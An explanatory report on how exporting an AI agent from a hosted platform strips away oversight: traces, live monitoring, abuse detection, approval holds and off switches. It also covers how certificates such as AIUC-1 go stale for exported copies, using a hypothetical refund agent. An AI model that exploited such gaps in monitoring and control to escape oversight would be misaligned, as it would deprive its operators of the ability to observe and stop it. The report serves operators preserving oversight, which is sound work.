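# Oversight of AI Agents After Export from a Hosted Platform

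## What an AI agent consists of and what exporting it means

An AI agent is a language model combined with instructions, tools and software that let it carry out a task in several steps. An agent that receives a refund request, for example, may look up the order, check it against the returns policy, refund the customer and leave a note on the file without further input, whereas a chatbot answers one question and waits for the next. Many organisations build agents on a hosted platform, a service whose provider runs the agent on its own computers and supplies monitoring, testing and administrative controls. Exporting an agent means taking it, or a copy of it, out of the account or service where its makers built it so that it runs somewhere else. The platform it leaves is the origin platform, and the person or organisation that runs it afterwards is the operator.

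An agent's files are usually easy to export. But much of the oversight on a hosted platform is work that the provider's staff and systems do every day, and exporting the files does not transfer that work.

This report uses an invented example throughout. A retailer has built a refund agent on a hosted platform, where it handles 2,000 requests a day. Before launch, testers gave the agent 600 cases with known answers, and it got 12 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The agent holds a certificate, which is a statement by a platform or an outside body that it met stated requirements when examined. The retailer exports the agent nine months before the certificate expires. If the error rate were the same on live requests, the agent would make about 40 wrong decisions a day. At 2,000 requests a day, it would handle about 540,000 requests before the certificate expired.

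### The parts of an agent

The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file or send a payment by itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the loop that turns the model into an agent. Software passes a request to the model, the model replies with a proposed action, the software carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The harness is the software that runs this loop, calls the tools and manages what the model receives at each step.

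Researchers often use "harness" to mean more than the loop software. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which makes everything except the model part of the harness. Gertler and colleagues likewise include tools, standing instructions and permissions. This broad definition works for comparing test scores, but it is less useful to someone about to export an agent, because the instructions, credentials and loop software are often stored in different places and may not be exported together. Here, "harness" therefore means only the loop software, and the other parts keep their own names.

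Changing the harness can alter an agent considerably even if the model stays the same. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. On one set of 50 programming tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, but that would be a difference of only five tasks (one success against six). Stronger evidence comes from a controlled comparison on 169 software-repair tasks, in which one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model throughout. The harness can also affect safety results. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported preliminary experiments in which its models' measured tendency to attack computer systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold under the harness and instructions of its released products, compared with its research set-up. OpenAI took that measurement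 itself, on a single evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues warn against treating it as a general multiplier. The result is still relevant to anyone who plans to keep the model and replace the software around it.

Instructions are the standing text that gives the model its role, the policy to apply and the form of its answers. If the refund agent's instructions tell it to ask a member of staff before paying out more than $200, it will probably do so, but nothing forces it to. A guardrail is a check that blocks, alters or escalates an agent's input, output or action. One in the payment software could hold every refund above $200 until a person approves it, whatever the model writes. Many agents also run inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits which files and networks their code can reach. Gertler and colleagues explain that approval rules and sandboxes fail separately,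 because an agent in an intact sandbox can still destroy the contents of its own workspace, and a cautious approval rule does nothing to contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

Tools turn the model's text into actions. *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, OpenAI's help page for agents that companies build inside ChatGPT, gives calendars, Slack, SharePoint and web search as examples, along with connections that companies write themselves. A tool that reaches a company system needs credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens. Builders of workspace agents can have each person who runs the agent sign in with their own account, or they can give the agent a shared connection, which may let everyone who can use the agent act through it. The refund agent needs a shared connection because the retailer's customers cannot sign in to its payment system.

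Stored knowledge is the material that builders attach, such as the returns policy. Memory is what the agent retains from earlier work. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), a workspace agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack. One agent can therefore have many memories, none of which appears in its instructions.

### What a hosted platform adds

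A trace is a record of each step of a run, including model calls, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes how traces work in Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosting service. The service records every event in an append-only log outside the process running the agent, so an investigator can reconstruct the whole run later. For workspace agents, OpenAI offers administrators traces of every run and an audit log of every change to every agent. If an agent mishandles a refund, the trace shows what it did, and the audit log shows whether somebody had recently changed its instructions.

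Testing can continue after launch. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes monitors on Google's platform that typically run every ten minutes, score a sample of live traces on measures such as safety, and send the scores to a dashboard. The customer chooses how much to sample. At 5%, the monitor would score 100 of the refund agent's 2,000 daily requests. Monitoring is meant to catch drift, a decline in quality as users' behaviour or outside data change. It depends on the agent sending the right records, including prompts, responses, instructions and tool definitions. If these are missing, the dashboard can stay empty even though the monitor is active.

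Model providers use abuse detection to enforce their own usage policies. To catch harmful use of its models, OpenAI by default logs the use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls those models. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days unless the law or a risk of harm requires longer. Some customers can get approval to have their content excluded from these logs. Abuse detection would very likely miss a refund agent that pays the wrong customers, because that error doesn't break a usage policy.

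Hosted agents also receive updates. Anthropic reports that agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as they approached the limit of the text the model could take in, so its engineers added resets to the harness. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush in this way, and the resets were no longer needed. Anthropic adjusts the harness on its hosted service as models change, but a customer with its own harness has to notice the mismatch and fix it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this point, though the example is specific and shows its own earlier engineering becoming outdated. Updates also mean that a hosted agent can change without anyone at the retailer touching it.

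Administrators use access controls to decide who may run, build and publish agents. OpenAI's workspace agents also request a person's approval before they write to another system, unless the builder changes that default.

The last function is the off switch. Administrators of workspace agents can unpublish or delete them, and a user of Claude Managed Agents can interrupt an agent in the middle of a task, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Such controls may not stop an agent everywhere it runs. In the Microsoft 365 administration console, administrators can "block" an agent for the whole organisation, but for agents that customers built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, the block affects only their availability in Copilot Chat, one of several places where an agent may run. Administrators can also stop an agent by cutting off its credentials. According to Microsoft's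 *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, they can disable one agent's identity or set a policy that refuses access tokens to a whole class of agents.

### Three kinds of export

A transfer moves the agent to another account or site on the same platform. The provider still runs the model and the harness, and the functions above remain available, although the new account's administrators may have set them differently. For example, the retailer might sell one of its brands and transfer the refund agent to the buyer's account.

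In a code export, the agent's code runs on the operator's own systems and still calls a provider's hosted model. OpenAI's *Agent Builder*, the guide to a visual tool for assembling agents, described an export of this kind, in which a customer could copy the code of a finished workflow and "use it anywhere". The code relied on the Agents SDK, a package of ready-made agent software. In this kind of application, OpenAI leaves the harness, secrets, tools and approval decisions to the operator.

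After export, the provider can still see some of what the agent does. Each model call passes through its servers and, by default, is recorded in its abuse logs. These calls contain much of what the agent did, because the harness feeds tool results back to the model. They don't show steps that the operator's code takes without calling the model, such as a guardrail that stops a payment. The provider may also receive traces. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, the Agents SDK normally has tracing switched on, and model calls, tool calls and guardrail checks appear in a dashboard on OpenAI's site. An operator may therefore be sending detailed traces to the old provider without having decided to, or may switch tracing off without replacing it.

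Full self-hosting puts both the agent's code and the model on systems that the operator controls. The operator must be able to download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An agent built on a closed model therefore has to switch models, which is a bigger change than the word "export" suggests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two models whose weights can be downloaded, says that OpenAI cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release if an attacker retrains them. It also says that some businesses will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models.

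*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts but not with a downloaded copy: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The list applies to any downloaded copy, although the paper is concerned with strangers' use of the most capable models. A host can roll out a fix to everyone, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot guarantee that users will adopt it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assigns usage monitoring to the sites that distribute models and to those who deploy them. For an agent inside one company, monitoring therefore falls to the operator.

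| Arrangement | Who can see the agent's actions | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, before export | The provider and the account's administrators | The owner and permitted editors; the provider, for the model and harness | The administrators and the provider |
| Transfer | The provider and the new account's administrators | The new owner and permitted editors; the provider, for the model and harness | The new administrators and the provider |
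| Code export | The operator, if it keeps records; the provider, for model calls and any traces it still receives | The operator, for everything except the hosted model; the provider, for that model | The operator; the provider, only by cutting off the model |
| Full self-hosting | The operator, if it keeps records | The operator | The operator |

In every row, however, whoever controls a system that the agent signs in to can lock the agent out by cancelling its credentials. A payment company could do this to the refund agent wherever it ran, but the agent would keep running and could still tell customers that their money was on its way.

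Product names do not follow these categories. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup where the customer supplies only the computer that runs the agent's commands and stores its files. OpenAI still runs the harness and, as its *Architecture* shows, keeps the session record. An agent in a "self-hosted sandbox" has therefore not left the platform and belongs in the top row of the table.

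### Moving and copying

Unlike moving an agent, copying it creates a second one. An administrator can move an agent in the Microsoft console by assigning it a new owner, who gains full rights to edit and delete it. The previous owner loses all access, including the right to read it. The "Duplicate" command for OpenAI's workspace agents copies an agent into a separate draft. A transfer between accounts can work either way, so it is worth checking which before relying on it.

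Code export and full self-hosting nearly always create a copy of the agent. The downloaded code describes the agent as it was at the time of download, and later versions published on the platform change only the original. The original stays on the platform until somebody deletes it or the provider closes the platform, as OpenAI did with Agent Builder on 30 November 2026, according to its *Migrate from Agent Builder*.

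Suppose the retailer keeps its original refund agent running for a few weeks after the export and splits the 2,000 daily requests between the original and the copy. A monitor on the platform flags a series of wrong decisions on orders paid for with gift cards, and a member of staff corrects the original's instructions. The original stops making the mistake, but the copy, which displays the same name and certificate, continues to make it until someone applies the correction there by hand. No alert will prompt anyone to do this, because the monitor scores only the traces that reach the platform. If an administrator responds to the continuing errors by deleting the refund agent from the platform's console, this removes the corrected original and leaves the faulty copy running.

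## Listing what the export carries and what it leaves behind

An operator who switches on an exported agent without checking it part by part will probably discover what is missing when the agent makes mistakes. It is less trouble to start with an inventory of everything the agent relied on at the origin platform and what happened to each item in the export.

The inventory should start from the running agent, because the export file doesn't show what it leaves out and builders forget things. A few weeks of traces will show which tools the agent called and which documents it searched, including any that a colleague attached months ago. The operator then adds the work the platform did around the agent, such as scoring live requests, and gives every item one of four verdicts.

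An item is **carried** if the copy includes it and can use it unchanged. Instructions are usually carried. The file that customers download from Boomi, a business-software company, contains the agent's instructions, tasks, tools and guardrail settings, according to Boomi's *Exporting an agent*.

An item is **carried but needs reconnecting** if the copy describes it but the item does not work yet. Boomi's file describes each tool but omits the credentials, so the company adds a PDF on how to set the tools up again.

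An item is **dropped with a warning** if the export or import procedure reports it as missing. Atlassian's *Export and import Rovo agents* says that an import can still succeed when Rovo, Atlassian's AI product, cannot recreate part of an agent on a new site. The result lists the knowledge sources, tools or subagents (helper agents) that Rovo skipped.

An item is **dropped silently** if the procedure finishes without mentioning it. Ada, which sells customer-service agents, says in *Snapshot API* that "the import succeeds and the Agent looks right", but a skipped step shows up only in a conversation. For example, Ada's export leaves out tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software. The written instructions that use such a tool are still imported, but they include a step that refers to a tool the new agent doesn't have. Ada documents this limit, but the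 person running the import may not have read the documentation, so whether an item counts as silently dropped should depend on what the procedure itself reports.

### The closure of Agent Builder

OpenAI launched Agent Builder as a beta product on 6 October 2025. Customers could use it to assemble agents, add guardrails, preview runs and keep old versions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025). On the same day, OpenAI added stored sets of test cases and automatic grading of traces to Evals, its testing product.

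Just under eight months later, on 3 June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would close both products, along with reusable prompts, which were instructions that customers stored on the platform and called from their own software. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests in Evals would become read-only on 31 October, and all three products would shut down on 30 November. Customers therefore had 180 days to leave, but could edit their existing tests for only the first 150.

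OpenAI wrote these notices before the closure, so they show only what it planned. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reported afterwards that OpenAI had switched off Agent Builder on 30 November, but the same article explains how to fetch code from the editor as though it were still open. Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, had warned just before the deadline that customers who didn't export in time would lose access to their workflows. The closure very likely went ahead on schedule, but the evidence is weak, and TecnoAndroid's report covers only Agent Builder.

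To export a workflow, a customer opened it, selected "Code" and then "Agents SDK", chose TypeScript or Python, and copied the result. Each workflow had to be exported separately. OpenAI then offered two ways to continue. Customers could run the code in their own application, which is a code export, or paste it into ChatGPT and ask the builder there to turn it into a workspace agent. The second option put the agent back on an OpenAI platform, in a different product.

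OpenAI did not guarantee that every behaviour would transfer unchanged. It told customers to review the order of steps, the events that start the agent, the tools and the permissions. Customers who moved to a workspace agent also had to review connected apps, sign-in and publishing settings separately. OpenAI said that workflows with "strong determinism at their core", where software sets what happens and in what order, might not migrate faithfully to a workspace agent.

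Suppose a refund agent's workflow compares each refund with a $200 limit and sends anything larger to a member of staff before the payment step can run. After conversion, the rule might survive only as a sentence in the instructions, which the model will usually but not always follow. Someone checking only whether the rule was present would still mark it as carried, so the inventory should also record what enforces each rule.

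The exported code did not include the tests saved in Evals or the text of reusable prompts, according to the developer Pasquale Pillitteri, cited by Infobae. Customers had to copy both separately. Software that still fetched its prompts from OpenAI's store would work normally until the store closed, and could then fail. OpenAI told customers to move the prompt text into their own code. It directed them to Promptfoo for testing, but Promptfoo can repeat the old tests only if someone has saved the cases.

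Customers also lost hosting. OpenAI kept ChatKit, its ready-made chat window, but would no longer run the software behind it for customers who had relied on Agent Builder. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer with several clients wrote that having to run this software themselves would make the tool uneconomic. Participants who rebuilt it reported start-up delays of about three seconds on Amazon's cloud and just under 20 seconds on an IBM server. These results come from individual set-ups and are weak evidence of typical performance, but they show that a list of what the export leaves behind should include hosting.

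OpenAI publishes its guardrail software openly, so customers could take it with them, but one participant in the thread found that version 0.2.1 did not install cleanly with Python 3.14. A developer in a hurry might remove the guardrail to get the agent running, and the working copy would then lack a check that the exported code contained.

### Comparing four export documents

Agent Builder's customers had to leave a product that was closing. Atlassian, Boomi, Ada and Oracle document an easier case, moving an agent's configuration between accounts, sites or environments of the same product. The table compares their export instructions, including Oracle's *Migrate AI Agents from One Instance to Another*. "Not stated" means that the instructions do not cover the item.

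| Item | Atlassian Rovo | Boomi | Ada | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Carried | Carried | Carried | Not itemised; the agents export as one file |
| Guardrails | Not stated | Carried, as settings | Partly: custom redaction patterns carried, built-in redaction switches left out | Not stated |
| Knowledge sources | References carried where possible; some unavailable sources skipped with a warning | Not stated | Sources and articles carried | Documents need uploading and publishing again |
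| Tools | Carried if available on the new site; inputs need setting up again | Carried, as settings | API tools carried; MCP and code tools left out | Email tool needs setting up again; others not itemised |
| Credentials | Left out | Left out | Left out | Sign-in for external tools needs setting up again |
| Test results | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Logs | Not stated | Not stated | Conversation data left out | Not stated |

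The four companies agree most closely on leaving out credentials. This is sensible because anyone who obtained a file containing the refund agent's payment key could use the key. Ada makes the missing secrets easier to restore by listing their names without their values.

None of the four mentions test results, and only Ada says what happens to records of past conversations. The other exports may still include them, but an operator should treat them as missing until someone finds them in the copy, because wrongly assuming they are there does much more harm than wrongly assuming they are missing.

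Ada's export shows why a broad row such as "guardrails" can mislead. It includes the patterns a customer wrote to hide personal data, but not the switches for Ada's built-in redaction. An administrator who saw the custom patterns in place might assume that the built-in redaction was on too.

Ada also offers a trial import, which lists what the real one would create, update and delete. The trial is worth running because if a customer imports the whole knowledge section, Ada deletes any article on the receiving agent that isn't in the file, and it has no undo command. But Ada warns that the trial's checks confirm that connections exist, "not that they match the source", so a refund agent connected to the wrong payment account could pass.

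The copy may also have a new identity. Atlassian gives an imported agent a new ID and default access settings, and makes the person who imported it the creator. The agent starts as an unpublished draft, which gives the operator a chance to inspect it. But a company register that lists agents by ID will not include the copy until someone adds it.

### Custom GPTs, plugins and ZIP files

OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers configure with instructions, files and connections to other services. The standard retirement date is 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, and customers with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027. OpenAI is moving creators to plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps inside ChatGPT.

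The agent stays on OpenAI's platform in this migration, but parts of it can still be lost. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) reported that conversation starters might not transfer and that customers would often have to rebuild custom actions, the connections they had written to outside software. The original GPT becomes read-only after migration, so its creator has to make any corrections to it before migrating, but can still use it for comparison until the retirement date.

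OpenAI's help page does not cover ZIP files and refers readers to a separate FAQ for the migration steps. The details here come from press reports of a notice that OpenAI sent to users. According to enlinea.pe, a Peruvian news site, people who could use the old GPT do not automatically get access to the plugin, so its creator has to share it again. The creator can download the plugin as a ZIP file and send it to people directly, or submit it for publication in OpenAI's directory, though OpenAI reviews submissions and will not accept all of them. Gestión's *OpenAI eliminará los ChatGPT personalizados desde el 11 de diciembre* also reports the ZIP option.

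OpenAI's developer documentation supports the account of directory review. It sets a minimum standard that plugins must meet to remain in the directory, and it tells developers submitting plugins originally built for Claude to fix every problem that OpenAI's scan finds before they submit. Neither news report describes a review of ZIP files that one user sends to another. The plugin's appearance in ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has reviewed it, and the inventory should record how the plugin arrived.

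### What a common file format can describe

Most of these exports work only within one company's product. Google Cloud's format is typical. The company's *Export format reference* describes an exported agent application as a ZIP file containing a folder of structured text files. Some values in these files apply only to one environment, so the operator has to fill them in again for a new one. Google Cloud's *Export and import* lists such fields, including the location of data stores, the account under which a tool runs and the version of a secret key.

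Open Agent Specification, which Oracle introduced in 2025, is meant to be a format that different products can share. A file in this format describes the agent's instructions, model and tools, including the information each tool takes in and returns. For an agent with a fixed workflow, it also describes the steps and their order. Software on the receiving system builds a working agent from this description. The file may not include the code for each tool, so the operator may still have to supply it.

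A shared format can reduce the rebuilding and make omissions easier to spot, because everyone knows where each part should appear. It could also standardise how an agent records its steps, so that an operator's monitoring software could read the records without conversion. An exported file can specify that a monitor should score 5% of requests and raise an alert if scores fall below a certain mark, but somebody still has to take over the platform's daily work of running the monitor, paying for the scoring and answering the alerts.

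The export also leaves behind the means to update or withdraw the agent. A file can record which version of the agent its makers last approved, but it cannot find later faults or deliver fixes. It can name the administrator who may stop the agent, but that gives the administrator no power over the system where the copy runs. The file also cannot carry the provider's abuse detection, which depends on where the model runs.

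### The refund agent's inventory

Suppose the retailer exports its refund agent as code and keeps calling the same hosted model. Its completed inventory might look like this.

| Part | Verdict | What the retailer finds | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and order of steps | Carried | Both are in the code | Compares them with the latest published version |
| Model | Carried | The code calls the same hosted model | Records the exact version |
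| General returns policy | Carried | The full text is in the code | Checks the date of the text |
| List of exceptions to the policy | Dropped silently | The code has only a reference to a file on the old platform | Copies the file and attaches it |
| Order and payment tools | Carried but needs reconnecting | The descriptions arrived without credentials | Issues new credentials for the copy alone |
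| Approval hold above $200 | Carried but needs reconnecting | The hold is in the payment software, which does not yet apply it to the copy | Adds the copy and attempts a $201 refund on a test account |
| Parcel-tracking connection | Dropped with a warning | The export tool listed it as unsupported | Rebuilds it |
| Memory | Dropped silently | Notes from earlier work stayed on the platform | Decides whether the copy needs them |
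| The 600 test cases and their results | Dropped silently | They are in the platform's testing product | Downloads them while the account is open |
| Past traces | Dropped silently | They are in the platform's log | Saves what it needs for comparison |
| Live scoring and alerts | Dropped silently | Nobody is scoring the copy's work | Arranges a replacement before launch |
| Provider's abuse detection | Carried | Model calls still reach the provider | Confirms the logging settings |
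| Administrators' off switch | Dropped silently | The console controls only the original | Sets up and tries a new one |
| Certificate | Carried, as a document | The certificate and its badge came with the files | Checks whether it still applies |

Separate credentials for the copy are worth the extra work, because the retailer can then cancel them without stopping the original.

The list of exceptions would be easy to miss. It covers goods that customers cannot return on the usual terms, such as opened headphones and made-to-order furniture. When the copy searches for the list, it finds nothing, and the model applies the general policy. The copy produces no error message, and its replies are polite, fluent and consistent with the document it has.

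Suppose 3% of requests involve an exception, both in the test set and among live customers. That would be 18 of the 600 test cases and about 60 of the 2,000 daily requests. If the original got all 18 right and the copy gets them all wrong, test errors rise from 12 (2%) to 30 (5%). Someone who looked only at the total might attribute the increase to the new harness. If testers grouped the cases by subject, they would see that the copy failed every case involving an exception and that results elsewhere had not changed.

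Without the test, the copy would make about 60 wrong decisions a day on top of the 40 expected from the original error rate. Most would favour the customer. People seldom complain about a refund they were not owed, so the retailer might not learn of the errors until its accounts team noticed the cost.

The retailer can check more quickly by comparing the traces of the original and the copy. If the original used the list about 60 times a day and the copy has not successfully opened it once in a day of normal traffic, the source is missing or the copy cannot reach it. The retailer can do this for every document and tool without judging whether any answer was correct.

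Before launch, the retailer can also ask both the original agent and the exported copy one question per source, each with an answer the model could not guess. One example is a $17 restocking fee for opened headphones that appears only in the list of exceptions. If the original gives the fee and the copy doesn't, the retailer has found a gap in what the copy can access. "Can I return a made-to-order sofa?" would be a weaker test because many shops refuse such returns, so the model might guess correctly.

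The retailer should repeat these questions with the copy's access to the old platform's storage blocked. Otherwise the copy may pass because a reference to the old file still works, then fail once someone closes the account. OpenAI similarly recommends that developers who submit plugins test them in a clean environment and confirm that nothing depends on undeclared files or credentials. A failure immediately after import may have a harmless cause. Ada warns that its agents may not find imported articles until the system has indexed them again, so the retailer should wait for indexing to finish and repeat the question before recording the source as dropped.

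## Checking whether the certificate still covers the copy

The retailer's inventory recorded the certificate as carried, but only as a document. The certificate is based on an examination of one agent, in one setting, on one date, so the retailer has to find out whether the copy still matches what the examiner saw. A certificate is stale if the retailer still displays it even though the agent, its setting or the known risks have changed since the examination.

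### Five facts and three verdicts

An operator needs five facts to make the comparison. A badge rarely shows them, so the operator has to get them from the certificate's scope statement, the audit report and the issuer's terms.

1. What the examiner examined: the version of the agent, including its model, instructions, tools and guardrails.
2. The setting: the platform the agent ran on, the permissions it had, and the monitoring and approval steps that were active.
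3. Who did the examining. An agent's maker, a platform and an outside auditor have different reasons to pass it.
4. The end date, and any tests that somebody has to repeat before then to keep the certificate valid.
5. The changes that end the certificate early, and whom the operator has to tell about them.

The operator should work in this order, because nobody can recognise a change without knowing what the examiner started with.

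The certificate still covers the copy if the copy matches the examined agent and setting, the end date has not passed, the repeat tests are up to date, and none of the listed changes has happened. It no longer covers the copy if the end date has passed, a required test is overdue, or the copy differs in a way that ends the certificate under the issuer's terms. The verdict is "cannot be determined" if the documents don't contain enough information to decide, for example because they name the agent without a version or never mention hosting.

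An operator should take the badge off the copy unless the certificate still covers it. If the operator can't tell whether it does, that is worth recording separately from a lapsed certificate, because a letter to the issuer may settle the question.

When a certificate lapses, the operator can no longer use it as evidence about the copy, but the lapse does not show that the copy is unsafe. The old test results may still be informative as a frozen evaluation, a result that nobody renews and that describes only the version and setting tested.

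### AIUC-1, a scheme in use

Companies already use AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, was among the first to be certified.

In July 2026, AIUC's *Response to Consultation* described the current certification procedure to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Accredited outside auditors assess the applicant's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. According to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent then receives thousands of adversarial prompts designed to make it misbehave. The audit therefore covers a live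 system in its own environment, whereas an exported copy has different logs and probably a different configuration.

The certificate lasts 12 months and needs technical testing at least every three months to stay valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page on the website for Fin, Intercom's agent. AIUC's requirements of 15 July 2026 apply that three-month limit to outside tests of harmful answers, answers outside the agent's remit, invented facts, tool calls and risks specific to the customer.

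After an export, these repeat tests can mislead the operator. Suppose the refund agent is exported three months after receiving an AIUC-1 certificate, with nine months remaining. The original stays on the platform and keeps passing AIUC's tests. This keeps the certificate current, but none of those tests involves the copy, which handles about 180,000 requests every three months. A recent test date is reassuring only if the operator knows which agent AIUC tested.

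The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. He advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

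Zeltser's larger objection is to AIUC's incentives. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Its founders reply that losses on certified agents would cost the company money, which gives it a reason to be strict. That argument has some force for an agent that AIUC insures, but much less for an exported copy that the policy may not cover.

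AIUC's filing includes a hypothetical case similar to the retailer's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include tool restrictions, transaction limits, records of tool calls and a test in which an assessor tries to provoke unauthorised actions. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, which applicants can leave out. An AIUC-1 certificate alone therefore doesn't show that anybody tested the retailer's $200 approval hold, and the retailer should look for the hold in the audit report.

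The retailer should also check whose agent the certificate names. AIUC told the Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured a particular agent properly. A certificate held by the platform may never have covered the retailer's own instructions and tools, even before the export.

AIUC's filing also lists ten groups of changes, including a change of hosting, that should lead a financial institution to reassess an agent. But AIUC offered the list as advice to institutions, not as a rule on when an AIUC-1 certificate lapses, so an operator who wants to know whether an export ends the certificate has to ask AIUC.

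The list is still a good way to prepare the question. The refund agent's code export falls into six of the ten groups:

- retrieval sources, because the list of exceptions is missing
- tools, because parcel tracking is missing
- credentials
- memory
- monitoring
- hosting

Restoring the list and the tracking connection would deal with two of these. AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the institution can show that the rest of the system is unaffected, so a retailer that has kept a careful inventory may have less work to do.

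### Proposals that tie a certificate to its setting

Three research proposals for certificates deal with changes more directly, but they are designs, so an operator should not expect to find one of these certificates attached to an agent.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an "autonomy certificate" that would set the highest level of independence at which an agent may operate. Its five levels run from an agent that helps only when a person directs it to one that a person can only watch and switch off. The developer would submit the agent with evidence for a particular level, and a third party would run private tests before issuing the certificate.

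An autonomy certificate would cover one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and one operating environment. If either changed, the developer would have to repeat the procedure, although a minor change might get a quicker review. It is less clear how this would apply to an export. In the proposal's example of a new environment, an agent moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, which changes the work it can do. Moving the refund agent to the retailer's servers changes where its software runs, but it may do exactly the same work there.

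*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a Profile that records the evidence that one deployed agent stays within stated limits. The Profile would identify the agent by its model version, harness, tools, credentials, accountable owner, and the platforms that host it and run its model. An agent moved to a new host would therefore no longer match its Profile.

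A Profile could end when its validity interval expires, which is after one month in both of the draft's worked examples, or when a change on its invalidation list voids it. Other changes on the list call only for partial retesting. Changes that would ordinarily void a Profile include a change of owner, the removal of a critical control, and a change of model or harness that can alter tested behaviour. With a one-month interval, the refund agent would handle about 60,000 requests between renewals, compared with about 730,000 over a 12-month certificate. The shorter interval limits how stale the evidence can get, but somebody has to pay for the renewals, and the draft leaves open which changes need a full new evaluation.

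The draft also proposes that a shared platform have its own Profile, and that the Profile of each agent hosted there rely on the platform's controls. If the platform's Profile became void, every agent Profile that relied on it would also become void. An exported agent no longer has those controls, so its old Profile would lose part of its basis even if the platform's Profile remained valid.

Hsu and colleagues would also have the Profile show who, if anyone, tested the agent. A Level 1 Profile records what an institution believes it has deployed, without any tests. Level 2 adds the institution's own tests, and Level 3 requires an independent assessor to run them. If parts of the Profile have different levels, the lowest becomes the overall level, so an independent check of the agent's permissions could not hide the fact that no one had tested its guardrails.

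Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a Trust Certificate that would tie a specific version of an agent to its tested behaviour, with a verdict of Approved, Conditional or Rejected. One of their examples suggests that identifying the version is not enough, because an error can also depend on where the agent works. During a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names. The same fault might have gone unnoticed at a bank whose customers' names have no accents. The example is a single anecdote from the system's developers.

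An agent can also be approved with many requirements untested. In Tuan and Sanyal's pilot, the test scenarios their method generated covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements. An operator who sees "approved" should therefore ask which requirements the tests covered.

### Platform screening and marketplace audits

Many agents have no certificate but have passed a platform's own screening, such as OpenAI's review of plugins for its directory. Screening can catch a package that breaks the platform's rules, but, like abuse detection, it would probably miss a refund agent that pays the wrong customers. The platform's later scans, and any stricter rules it adopts, will not cover a copy that has already been exported.

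A marketplace audit is also tied to its date. Suppose a security firm examines every agent on a marketplace on 1 March and finds no malicious code in version 14 of the refund agent. If the retailer exports version 15 on 1 June, the audit does not cover the copy because the version has changed. If the retailer had exported version 14, the audit would still cover the code, but not the new host or the quality of the agent's decisions. The listing might be marked "audited" with no date, and then the operator cannot tell which version the firm examined.

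### Fingerprints and cloned badges

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing even one character in the file produces a different string. If the copy's files produce the same fingerprint that the examiner recorded for the agent's files, the two sets of files are, for practical purposes, identical. The retailer can use a match to show that it has the code and instructions the examiner saw.

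The fingerprint covers only the files used to calculate it. In a code export, those files identify the model only by name, so the fingerprint stays the same if the provider changes the model behind that name. It would also match for a copy connected to a payment account without the $200 hold, and for the copy that had lost its list of exceptions.

In full self-hosting, the operator can also fingerprint the model's weights. This improves the check, but it still doesn't cover the agent's permissions, the settings used to run the model or the guardrails in other systems. A failed match is also weak evidence by itself that the agent behaves differently. Correcting a spelling mistake in a programmer's note changes the fingerprint without affecting any refunds, so somebody has to check what changed.

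Hsu and colleagues would fingerprint a much larger record, including the tool list, permissions and control settings. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered the record, but the operator would still have to compare the record with the running copy.

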